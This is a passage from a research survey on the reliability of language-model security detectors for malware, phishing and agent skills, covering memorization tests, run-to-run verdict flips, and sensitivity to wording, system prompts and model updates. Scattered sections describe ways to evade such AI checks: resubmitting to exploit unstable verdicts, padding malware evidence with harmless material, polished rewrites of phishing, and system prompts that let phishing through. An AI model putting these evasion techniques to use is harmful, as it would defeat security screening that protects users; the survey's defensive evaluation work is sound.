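Saul and colleagues ran the most relevant test for malware. BODMAS is several years older than the January 2025 knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, so they collected sandbox reports for nearly 5,000 malicious programs first seen in 2026, sampled evenly across 520 malware families. Google withdrew access to the model during the experiment, so the researchers switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote detection rules from 4,307 of the new samples. The rules that passed the researchers' checks caught 93.9% of the other 589, compared with 94.2% on BODMAS.

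This is good evidence that the rules do not depend on old, well-documented malware, but it is weaker evidence about direct verdicts. Gemini processed only the reports it used to write the rules, and ordinary software then applied those rules to the test files. Having memorized a test file could therefore help only indirectly, for example through what Gemini had learned about its malware family. For a direct verdict, Gemini processes the test file's own report, so memorization could help much more. Saul and colleagues did not repeat their direct-verdict test on the 2026 samples. They also had no new benign files, so the experiment does not show whether false alarms would increase.

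Evertz and colleagues tested directly for memorized text. They gave seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, the first half of each of 100 commit messages from PrimeVul, together with the project name and commit identifier. They did the same with 100 functions. No model completed any message or function correctly, even when answers that shared 75% of their words with the original counted as correct.

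To test whether safety training was hiding memorized text, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete messages. It still reproduced none of the originals. This weakens that explanation, but also raises doubts about the probe, which may miss material that a model has seen and cannot reproduce. A search for the PrimeVul projects in web crawls found nothing, although it covered only the crawls listed in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which are years older than the models tested.

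Two studies of related tasks reached similar results. *PromptArmor* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to detect malicious instructions hidden in the data that AI agents read. To check for memorization, the study split each AgentDojo benchmark sample at a random point and asked the model to continue the first part. Similarity to the real ending averaged 0.34, and only 3.5% of samples passed the 0.6 threshold for memorization. *PentestEval* (2025), a penetration-testing benchmark, compared models' performance on vulnerabilities made public before each model's cutoff with their performance on newer or undisclosed ones. The models did not do consistently or substantially better on the older ones.

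Every sample in Basciano and colleagues' malware collections is older than the models they tested, so the models could have memorized some of them. To remove possible cues, they deleted all quoted strings and section names from the evidence. On malware from 2017 and benign test files, the AUROC of CLM-8B's trained readout fell only from 0.9474 to 0.9408. The strings alone gave an AUROC of 0.6548. At an unchanged threshold, removing the strings raised recall from 52.63% to 61.34% and the false positive rate from 1.17% to 2.58%. On balance, the strings had made files look benign, which is the opposite of the expected effect if they mainly helped the model recognise known malware.

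This result is also limited because the readout was trained on labelled files, so it doesn't test a large model answering from general knowledge. Recall on the direct verdict question also hardly changed, going from 4.45% to 4.05%, but it was already too low to fall much.

Together, these tests make it unlikely that memorized samples explain most of the measured accuracy of the rules or the trained readout. It is still unclear whether they explain most of the accuracy of a large model's direct verdicts on old public malware.

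### Old corpora and recycled phishing emails

Old data is an especially strong concern in phishing research. Real email is private, so many studies reuse the same few public collections. These include the Enron corpus, which contains the company's internal email from the early 2000s, and the Nazario corpus, a long-running collection of phishing messages.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) combines 2,500 legitimate emails from Enron with 2,500 phishing emails from Nazario, sent between 2015 and 2024. BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached 98.55% validation accuracy after fine-tuning. A model could come close to that score by learning to tell one energy company's office email from messages written at least a decade later, so the score does not show how well BERT would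 separate phishing from legitimate email of the same period.

Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-parameter version of Mistral on a well-known public version of the Enron corpus before any fine-tuning. The models labeled messages as spam or legitimate with 49% to 56% accuracy on a nearly balanced set, which is close to chance, and their F1 scores were 0.44 to 0.48. Public availability alone was therefore not enough for these models to label the messages reliably. If they had seen the messages in training, they had not retained the labels in a form they could use, though larger models may memorize more.

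Near-copies are a better-documented problem. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, examined DataPhish 2025, which contains 3,075 emails written by people and three language-model rewrites of each. When they split the emails at random, 96% of the test emails had another version of the same original in the training set. An earlier version of their detector, which compares emails with known examples, caught 99.7% of the phishing emails in this group, but only 82.1% of those among the 89 test emails with no other version in the training set.

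The date in the dataset's name is also misleading. After the researchers kept all versions of an email on the same side of the split, about 602 of the 900 phishing test emails still belonged to groups containing a near-copy of an older public email, mainly from Nazario. Those older emails could have been in a model's training data years before 2025.

Hakim and colleagues removed these overlaps, then tested across collections. They trained classifiers on Nazario phishing and legitimate email from SpamAssassin, another old public corpus, and set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. On DataPhish, the classifiers flagged 20.2% to 22.9% of legitimate emails. They still separated phishing from legitimate email well, with AUROCs of 0.977 to 0.989, but the thresholds set using the old legitimate email were wrong for DataPhish. A poor result on a newer corpus therefore does not prove that the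 older result depended on memorization.

The language model gpt-oss-120b received no training examples. With its threshold set using the same old emails, it flagged only 0.7% of the legitimate emails and caught 56.4% of the phishing emails.

Hakim and colleagues tested more directly how much a detector depends on exact wording. They trained detectors on human-written emails from DataPhish and tested them on unrelated emails that a language model had rewritten. A detector that matched words against known phishing caught 27.2% of the rewritten phishing emails, compared with 44.0% of human-written ones. The version that compared meaning caught 87.7% of the rewritten phishing emails and 87.6% of the human-written ones.

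### Tests that separate memory from analysis

The strongest safeguard is to test only on artifacts that appeared after the model's training cutoff, as Evertz and colleagues recommend. DataPhish shows that a dataset's date is not enough, so researchers also need to search for older near-copies. For code, *BenchChecker* (2026) uses project histories to check whether a bug fix existed before a model's cutoff. Malware researchers also need new benign files, which are harder to obtain. Saul and colleagues point out that MalwareBazaar lists only malware and that copyright often prevents sharing benign programs.

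When the test files span a model's training cutoff, researchers can compare its accuracy on files from before and after that date. A clear drop on the newer files is a warning sign of leakage, although Evertz and colleagues write, apparently by mistake, that it may indicate the absence of leakage. The comparison is useful only if both periods have a similar mix of malicious and benign files and similar types of malware. Running a model with an earlier cutoff on the same files also helps. If both models do equally badly on the newer files, those files are probably harder. If the model with the later cutoff does better only on files that became public between the two cutoffs, memorization becomes a more likely explanation.

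Memorization probes help when the dates are unclear, but a negative result is weak evidence. Researchers can ask a model to complete a known sample, or check whether it assigns the sample unusually high probability. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which such signals did little to separate modern models' training texts from other texts. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes first showing the model other examples from the same dataset. These usually make an unfamiliar dataset easier to predict, but tend to reduce the model's confidence on one it has memorized. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal.

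Masking tests whether the verdict depends on recognisable details. Researchers can hide hashes, filenames, product names and distinctive strings, then run the same files again. Deleting a suspicious domain also removes real evidence, so a fall in recall does not prove memorization. Either cause could explain the lower recall that Choi measured after deleting indicator fields. Replacing each detail with an invented one of the same kind would be a cleaner test, because it would remove the details a model might have memorized but preserve evidence such as contact with an unfamiliar domain.

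## Why the same artifact gets different verdicts on repeated runs

Most accuracy tests record one verdict per artifact, but the same model may give a different verdict when it judges the same evidence again. An artifact that counted as a success in one run can therefore count as a miss in the next. The flip rate is the share of artifacts whose verdict changes between runs.

### Variation that remains at temperature zero

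The most familiar cause is sampling, the random choice of each token. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but verdicts can still vary. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which Cisco's skill-scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero.

The remaining variation starts with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model computes the score of every token from a huge number of such additions.

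A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same sandbox report can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy hour and a quiet one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a server given exactly the same set of requests will compute exactly the same scores, and that people are mostly wrong to blame the unpredictable order in which the processor's parallel cores finish. A slight difference in scores matters when two tokens nearly tie, because it can swap the first and second choice, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

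Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This change increased processing time from 26 to 42 seconds in a separate test with a smaller model.

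Hardware can also change a verdict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation in output. It also found that reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. A detector that writes its reasons before its label probably has the same weakness. If the label comes first, rounding can change it only when the most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities.

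### Agents that collect different evidence

An agent's verdicts can also vary because it chooses which evidence to examine. In the alert-triage benchmark of *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), for example, each agent starts with one alert and searches a live store of security logs. If an agent looks up the user account first in one run and the network address first in another, it may base the two verdicts on different records.

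*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same tasks repeatedly and found that 60% of the divergence between runs began in the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted the different sequences of actions that four models took on identical questions, over 8,000 runs. The averages ranged from 2.3 sequences per question for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

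Runs can take different routes to the same answer, so these figures don't measure how often the verdict changes. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) did compare outcomes, having models look for a known flaw in web plugins three times each. No model gave the same results in all three runs, though Gemini came close.

### How small chances add up

Suppose each run independently returns "malicious" with probability p and "benign" otherwise. Then k runs all return "malicious" with probability p^k and all return "benign" with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least two verdicts differ with probability 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

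| Chance of "malicious" in each run | Two runs disagree | Three runs disagree | Ten runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 63% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 99.8% |

A flip rate from ten runs will thus look much worse than one from three, even for the same detector.

A single flip rate also doesn't show how the instability is distributed across files. Three runs will disagree on 27% of files if every file gets its usual verdict with probability 0.9, or if 36% of the files get either verdict with equal probability and the rest never change. Ten runs would distinguish the two cases, because they would disagree on 65% of files in the first and 36% in the second. The second case is easier to manage, because an operator can find the unstable files and send them to an analyst.

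Instability also helps a persistent attacker. If a registry blocks a malicious package with probability 0.9 and scans every resubmission afresh, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. The registry could store its first verdict under the file's hash, but the attacker could change a single byte to get a new hash and another scan.

### Skill detectors with steady scores and unsteady verdicts

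Yang and colleagues ran four skill detectors three times with Qwen3.6 on each of their seven datasets. F1 was mostly stable, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 in 23 of the 28 detector-dataset pairs. Individual verdicts changed far more, especially in the two datasets of skills collected from public marketplaces.

| Detector | MalWild, verdicts changed | MalWild, F1 deviation | MalSkillBench-Wild, verdicts changed | MalSkillBench-Wild, F1 deviation |
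|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 16.3% | 0.010 | 2.4% | 0.003 |
| skillspector | 57.4% | 0.027 | 42.2% | 0.016 |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% | 0.020 | 10.2% | 0.004 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% | 0.061 | 31.9% | 0.011 |

F1 can stay the same across runs while individual verdicts change. For example, a detector might scan ten malicious skills, A to J, three times and never flag a benign skill. It misses A and B in the first run, C and D in the second, and E and F in the third. Because it misses two skills every time, recall is always 80% and F1 is always 0.89, so the standard deviation of F1 is zero. Yet six of the ten skills got different verdicts across the runs.

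The combination with the highest flip rate, 64.3%, also had the least stable F1, so its instability was partly visible in the average. Skillspector's F1 on MalSkillBench-Wild barely moved while 42.2% of its verdicts changed, which makes it a clearer case of hidden instability.

The 64.3% figure is close to random behaviour. Each run either blocks a skill or doesn't, so when three runs disagree, they split two to one and two of the three pairs disagree. Two runs on the same MalWild skill would therefore disagree about 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. MalWild is a hard dataset, however, because an earlier study had labelled all of its benign skills malicious.

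The detectors' designs may explain some of the differences in stability. Skill-scanner, the most stable, makes a single model call, and the model cannot remove findings from its rules. Skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard use several calls and then apply a cut-off to the result. In skillspector, a second model pass keeps a finding only if its confidence is at least 0.6, so a small change in that confidence can remove the finding and unblock the skill. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they ran AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6's reasoning turned off, which may also have affected its stability. Being an agent does not seem decisive, since skill-vetter is also an agent and changed its verdicts less often than skillspector in every dataset.

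### Ten runs on the same programs

Choi had three models judge 30 Windows and 29 Linux programs ten times each at a temperature of 0.1. The models used both methods from the main test, direct labels and scored claims. The table shows the share of programs with the same result in all ten runs. Under "Alert", suspicious and malicious count as one outcome.

| Model and method | Windows, same label | Windows, same alert decision | Linux, same label | Linux, same alert decision |
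|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 63.3% | 70.0% | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, direct | 63.3% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| GLM-5.2, direct | 70.0% | 90.0% | 82.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored claims | 50.0% | 66.7% | 72.4% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored claims | 66.7% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 82.8% |
| GLM-5.2, scored claims | 53.3% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 96.6% |

A third method also scored claims, but added a second model pass that marked how well the evidence supported each one. It produced the lowest label agreement, 36.7% for Gemini on Windows programs, compared with a high of 93.1% across the full range of results.

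Malicious programs had less stable labels than benign ones in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, platform and method. One likely reason is that two labels, suspicious and malicious, both fit a malicious program. Consistent with this, GLM's direct labels for Windows programs changed for nine malicious programs and no benign ones, but only three of the nine switched between an alert and no alert. The exception was Gemini's direct labelling of Windows programs, which was stable for 13 of 15 malicious programs but only six of 15 benign ones. Gemini also raised the most false alarms on Windows programs in the main test, so many benign programs may be borderline cases for it.

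Ten runs are a strict test, because a program with a 95% chance of getting the same label each time still has a 40% chance of at least one change. Two runs are more likely to agree. When Choi later repeated the direct question on malicious programs, 91.8% of 1,759 pairs had the same label, although the providers may have changed some models in between. For GLM, 84.0% of pairs matched. If all files were equally unstable and had two possible labels, that rate would imply that about 40% of them get the same label in all ten runs. In Choi's ten-run test, 15 of 29 malicious programs (52%) did, so the two results are roughly compatible.

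### Why a fixed formula did not stabilise the verdict

The scoring formula is repeatable. When Choi reapplied it to 9,456 stored lists of claims, it reproduced every label. But a new run starts with a new model call, which can list different claims or give them different severities.

Suppose GLM lists two claims about a program. The first, about suspicious use of system functions, has a weight of 2.2 and a severity of 3, which multiplies the weight by 1. The second, about a network address, has a weight of 1.0 and a severity of 2, which multiplies the weight by 0.75. The total is 2.95, just below GLM's threshold of 3.025, so the label is benign. If GLM rates the severity of the network address as 3 in the next run, the total becomes 3.2 and the label changes to suspicious.

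On Windows, the unstable programs tended to have scores near the threshold. For GLM, their median distance from it was 0.80, compared with 3.30 for the stable programs. For DeepSeek, it was 0.28, compared with 3.40. This pattern did not appear on Linux. On both platforms, the number of claims and the total score varied more for the unstable programs. Direct labels gave steadier alert decisions than scored claims for every model on both platforms.

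The agreement figures are uncertain, because a single program shifts them by about three percentage points. The support marks in the third method did not affect the score, so it effectively repeated the ordinary claims method. Even so, agreement on Windows programs fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Gemini and rose from 53.3% to 70.0% for GLM.

### Reading a probability instead of drawing a word

A detector can avoid sampling by comparing the model's probability for an answer with a threshold. If the probability of "malicious" is 0.6, sampling returns "benign" four times in ten, but a threshold of 0.5 gives "malicious" every time.

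Basciano and colleagues found that sampling changed 1.88% of Qwen3-8B's decisions and 15.16% of Foundation-Sec-8B's. When they instead read the probability in one pass from CLM-8B, which is built on Qwen3-8B, no decisions changed, even after a server restart.

Some variation can remain. In the separate test that repeated a request, about five of CLM-8B's 916 verdicts flipped. The model ran on the researchers' own workstation, where no other customers' requests altered the batches, so a busy shared service might be less consistent.

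CLM-8B's trained readout can also give different verdicts from one training run to the next. Versions trained from different random starting points disagreed on an average of 1.26% of test files. In another experiment, training stopped too early for two of five versions. Those two caught only 50.10% and 60.75% of the malware, while the other three caught between 88.75% and 90.73%. The two also did poorly on the validation files, so a routine check would have identified them before use.

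### Repeated runs on phishing

There is less evidence for phishing. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) ran 15 open models five times each on 40 websites, half of them phishing, at temperature zero. It tested two shortened versions of each page, keeping at most 5% of the original code in one and at most 50% in the other. Its table of changed verdicts compares these two versions, so it does not show how often verdicts changed on identical inputs.

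Its other counts partly show whether verdicts changed between runs. If a model gives each page the same verdict in all five runs, its total for each verdict must be a multiple of five. On the longer pages, deepseek-r1:70b returned 66 "phishing" and 134 "not phishing" verdicts, so at least one page received both. All the counts for gemma3:12b were multiples of five, as they would be if its verdicts never changed.

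Some models also varied in whether they gave a usable verdict. In 59 of the 1,200 combinations of model and page version, some runs returned a valid answer and others did not. In 58 of those, one run differed from the other four. The odd run was often the first. The study suggests that the software may have still been warming up, and recommends discarding that run.

Flip rates for phishing emails appear to be unreported. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a comparison of phishing-email detectors, ran each model once and calls for repeated trials. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) tested how well models identify the brand that a phishing page imitates. Gemini's accuracy on screenshots was nearly the same at the lowest temperature setting (94.45%) and at temperature 1 (94.32%), but as with the skill detectors, a steady average could hide many changes in individual answers.

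### When majority voting helps

One remedy is to run the detector three times and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.9 this is 0.972, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. For p = 0.4 it is 0.352, which is worse than a single run. With five runs, the probability that the majority is right is 0.991 for p = 0.9 and 0.317 for p = 0.4.

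Voting therefore makes the model's most frequent answer even more frequent. It can correct an occasional slip, but not a mistake that the model makes in most runs, such as treating a change of proxy settings as strong evidence of malware. With enough runs, the vote on a file that triggers such a mistake would almost always give the same wrong verdict.

An operator mainly worried about misses could instead flag a file if any of three runs flags it. Malware that each run catches with probability 0.9 would then get through only once in a thousand. But a benign file with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each run would have a 27% chance of being flagged.

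With four possible labels, three runs can return three different answers and leave no majority, so it may be better to vote first on whether to raise an alert. An agent has to repeat the whole investigation, because repeating only the final question would give every vote the same evidence. One of the five approaches in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* does this. Three runs also cost about three times as much as one.

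Consistent behaviour does not reliably indicate a right answer on difficult cases. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agents that took similar steps on each run were right more often overall, but on the hardest questions, the answer was wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently.

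## How wording, presentation and model version change the verdict

Repeating an identical request shows only how much a verdict varies by chance. A detector that almost always gives the same verdict on an artifact can still change it when someone rewords the question, lists the permitted answers in another order or updates the model.

### What should happen when the facts stay the same

Suppose the evidence describes a program that starts at login and sends saved passwords to a remote server. Four kinds of change do not alter those facts.

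| Change | Example | Consistent response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is this program malware?" becomes "Is this file malicious software?" | The same answer |
| Inversion | The question becomes "Is this program benign?" | The opposite answer, which keeps the verdict the same |
| Option order | "Malicious or benign?" becomes "Benign or malicious?" | The same option |
| Harmless padding | The evidence gains ordinary imported functions and strings | The same verdict |

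Probabilities should agree as well, so a detector that gives "malware" 80% should give "benign" 20% when the question is inverted. Padding can justify a slightly lower probability of malware, because ordinary functions are weak evidence of ordinary software, but they don't cancel out the password theft. A detector that calls every file malicious would pass all four tests, so the results mean little unless its accuracy is also known.

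### The same model under each test

Basciano and colleagues ran these tests on the direct verdict question, using 916 Windows programs. They counted a probability of at least 0.5 as a yes.

| Change | CLM-8B, verdicts flipped | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| None (request repeated) | 0.55% | – |
| Options swapped | 0.00% | 0.00% to 35.97% |
| Question inverted | 1.31% | 1.31% to 61.88% |
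| 10% harmless padding | 1.40% | – |
| Question paraphrased | 26.14% | – |

The paraphrase figure is an average over ten rewordings, and the padding figure covers the 712 files whose padded evidence fit within the model's input limit.

CLM-8B would look very robust if tested only on inversion, option order and padding, but an average paraphrase changed about one in four of its verdicts. Its design probably explains the perfect score on option order. The model converts each possible answer into a list of numbers separately, then measures how closely each one matches the evidence and question, so the order of the answers should make no difference. The wording of the question, however, is part of that calculation.

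Other models were sensitive to different changes. Swapping the options flipped 35.97% of Liquid d1-3B's verdicts. Inversion flipped 61.88% of Liquid d1-omni-600M's verdicts, more than if it had answered at random.

One possible cause of inversion failures is that a model attaches a fixed meaning to the word "yes". *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tested this on other decision tasks by swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no". The AUROC of one model, Laya, fell from 0.938 to 0.232. Laya still separated the two classes, but in the wrong direction, so changing the threshold could not correct the error. The reversal did not occur with neutral option names.

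The repeated request in the table gives a noise floor, the number of verdicts expected to flip when nothing has changed. *Prism-1* (2026) used the same control on two commercial decision models. Varying the listed options changed 4.7% of answers from Jev and 7.6% from Mercury Decide, while identical copies changed 1.3% and 0.7%. For CLM-8B, inversion flipped the verdict on about 12 files, barely above the floor of five, whereas paraphrasing flipped far more.

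### Trained readouts are sensitive too

Training on labelled files did not stop paraphrasing from changing verdicts. Paraphrasing flipped 23.40% of CLM-8B's decisions from the behaviour questions and 23.22% of those from its trained readout. The rate was somewhat lower, at 18.81%, for an ensemble of the two.

These methods had learned from answers to one exact wording, so a paraphrase gave them input unlike their training data. Basciano and colleagues also compared plain-language behaviour questions with versions that used ATT&CK or capa vocabulary, treating them as separate question designs with trained combiners. The designs ranked files about equally well in 37 of 39 comparisons. The choice of wording therefore seems to matter less than changing it after training.

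Padding the evidence with harmless material had a similar effect. When padding made up 25% of the evidence, it changed none of CLM-8B's direct verdicts and only 4.05% of its answers to the behaviour questions. But on 111 malicious files, recall fell from 78.38% to 41.44% for the combined behaviour questions and from 88.29% to 50.45% for the trained readout. Many small shifts towards "benign" pushed malware below the detectors' thresholds.

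### Wording can move a hidden threshold

Average accuracy can hide these changes when corrections offset new errors. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), which tested models on general questions about images and text, found that reordering the options changed 24.19% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering lost many more correct decisions than repeating the question in a fixed order, and that majority voting recovered few of the decisions lost to reordering.

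*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models detected vulnerabilities when the code stayed the same but the surrounding text changed. One prompt stressed that recognising safe code avoids delays, and another that missing a vulnerability could cause a breach. On C and C++ code, the share of vulnerabilities that GPT 5.2 caught was 21.5 percentage points higher with the second prompt, but its false positive rate was also 21.7 points higher. The warning made the model more likely to flag code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

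A message about avoiding delays lowered recall by about 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt, while a warning about a breach hardly changed it. An operator who adds a reasonable-sounding reminder about false alarms could therefore lose many detections.

Shahriar and colleagues also varied the supposed author of the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different verdicts on 27 vulnerabilities depending on whether the author was a junior developer or a principal security engineer. It flagged 12 of them only with the junior author and 15 only with the senior one. Because these changes nearly offset each other, its recall differed by only 0.73 points.

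### The Trustworthiness Calibration Framework

*Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) combines three kinds of reliability in a single score. Its paraphrase test rewords the email instead of the question.

The framework's index is

TCI = 1 − [0.5 × ECE + 0.2 × V + 0.3 × (1 − R)].

ECE is expected calibration error, calculated over ten groups of emails with similar confidence. V measures consistency as the variance of F1 over five runs, divided by the mean F1. R is the share of emails that keep their verdict after paraphrasing. To paraphrase the emails, the researchers replaced words with synonyms and changed punctuation, and they kept only paraphrases that a separate language model rated at least 0.9 for similarity to the original.

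| Model | ECE | V | R | TCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 0.954 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.88 | 0.948 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.84 | 0.937 |

Paraphrasing changed 9% of GPT-4's verdicts and 16% of those from DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task. With heavier rewording, at a similarity of 0.8, agreement (R) fell to 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for DeBERTa. But GPT-4's agreement was only 0.93 even at a similarity of 1.0, where the meaning should not have changed, so much of its 9% may be ordinary variation between runs.

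Cross-dataset stability is one minus the average distance between a model's TCI on each of five email collections and its mean TCI. All three models scored between 0.986 and 0.992.

Ganiuly and Smaiyl chose the weights by hand (0.5 for calibration, 0.2 for V and 0.3 for paraphrasing), and other weights could rank detectors differently. For example, with V at zero, a detector with an ECE of 0.02 and an R of 0.80 scores 0.93, while one with an ECE of 0.10 and an R of 0.90 scores 0.92. If the calibration and paraphrasing weights are swapped, the second detector leads by 0.92 to 0.894. The order of the three tested models does not depend on the weights, because GPT-4 was best on every component and DeBERTa worst. Still, a detector that changed its verdict on every paraphrased email could score 0.70 if it were otherwise perfect.

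The consistency term is a poor measure of how stable verdicts are. As with agent skills, F1 can stay stable while individual verdicts change. Even large swings in F1 barely affect the TCI. If five runs gave F1 scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, V would be 0.007 and would lower the TCI by 0.0014. A flip rate for individual emails would be more informative.

The published numbers also need checking. The formula gives DeBERTa a TCI of 0.927, not the published 0.937. GPT-4's V of 0.010 implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 in F1, which is hard to reconcile with an average F1 of 0.961.

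### Prompts that change the phishing policy

A prompt that alters the detector's priorities can change its verdicts much more. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models with ten system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. With each prompt, each model decided whether an email assistant should follow or block the links in 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, for a total of 220,000 judgements.

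GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails with a security-first prompt and 97% with one that stressed efficiency. Averaged over all models, detectors given the security-first prompt let through 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones. With the efficiency prompt, the figures were 55% and 26%.

These prompts asked for different behaviour, so the results do not measure consistency the way a paraphrase test does. A model told to avoid delays may simply be following its instructions. But a company could write such a prompt to make an assistant more helpful without realising that it had also changed its phishing filter.

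A prompt that works for one model can also fail badly on another. In one prompt, Litvak told models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. A later version let them block an email whose domains matched if something else looked suspicious. This change raised the false positive rate by 2.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 65.0 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The test emails, written by a language model, also favoured the matching rule because 98.4% of the legitimate ones had matching domains. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails whose domains did not match, as when a colleague shares a document hosted elsewhere, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them.

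*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) compared a minimal prompt with one that listed five warning signs. With the list, Grok-3's reported recall rose from 65.0% to 97.5%, but its precision fell from 71.4% to 34.3%. The direction of these changes is plausible, but the exact figures are doubtful, because a single pass over the test's 20 phishing emails cannot give a recall of 97.5%.

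Hasan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in polished business language. Claude Sonnet 4 then missed 24 of them, GPT-4o missed eight and Grok-3 missed none. Grok-3's result may partly reflect a tendency to flag emails of any kind, since it flagged 24.1% of legitimate English emails in another test. Translating emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi raised Grok-3's average false positive rate to 43.3% and Claude's from 2.4% to 24.1%, so a filter tested only in English could block far more legitimate mail in other languages.

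### Missed indicators and invented ones

Prompt strategy also affects what a model reports about an artifact. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose from 47 types of malicious indicator, such as data theft or hidden code. They compared five prompt strategies, including zero-shot, which only asks for the answer, and self-consistency, which generates several chains of reasoning and keeps the most frequent answer.

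The table below counts three types of partly or wholly wrong response. The percentages show each type's share of its row because the number of usable responses varied by strategy.

| Strategy | Found some, missed others, invented none | Found some, missed others, invented some | Found none, invented some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2,938 (26%) | 7,661 (67%) | 811 (7%) |
| Self-consistency | 547 (6%) | 7,994 (89%) | 410 (5%) |

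With zero-shot prompts, the models more often left out indicators without adding false ones. With self-consistency, they reported more indicators, including more that the packages did not contain. The average F1 for indicators was 0.431 with zero-shot prompts and 0.486 with self-consistency, a small difference that does not show the change in the kind of error. An analyst has to search for indicators that a report left out, and also has to disprove any false ones it added.

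The prompting strategy mattered more for the verdict on the whole package. Average F1 ranged from 0.23 with a few worked examples in the prompt to 0.74 with zero-shot prompts. That test used only ten malicious packages.

### Related names, different models

A detector can also change without anyone in the company editing it, because providers update their models and a general model name can refer to different snapshots (fixed versions) at different times. Evertz and colleagues measured the possible effect by repeating a hate-speech experiment whose original paper had identified its model only as "GPT-4".

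| Snapshot | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 87.07% | 82.05% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 95.52% | 41.03% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 88.07% | 61.54% |

The snapshots seemed to differ in how they separated toxic tweets from hateful ones. The oldest snapshot labelled one abusive tweet about unvaccinated people as identity-based hate, while the newest called it toxic but not hateful. A malware or phishing detector could shift in the same way between "suspicious" and "malicious". Evertz and colleagues also found that 53 of the 72 security papers they reviewed did not identify their models precisely enough to reproduce the work.

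It is hard for users to prove that a provider has silently changed its service. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The study suggests that a change in the provider's infrastructure may have caused the failure, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

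*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates could raise a model's average accuracy while breaking answers that had been right, and that no single signal, including the model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the same problem in models that graded search results. With one prompt, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke correct grades in only 2.3% of cases. After minor updates, a prompt with a multi-step rubric usually broke more of them, perhaps because a change in any step could alter the final grade. Detectors that combine many narrow questions may face the same risk.

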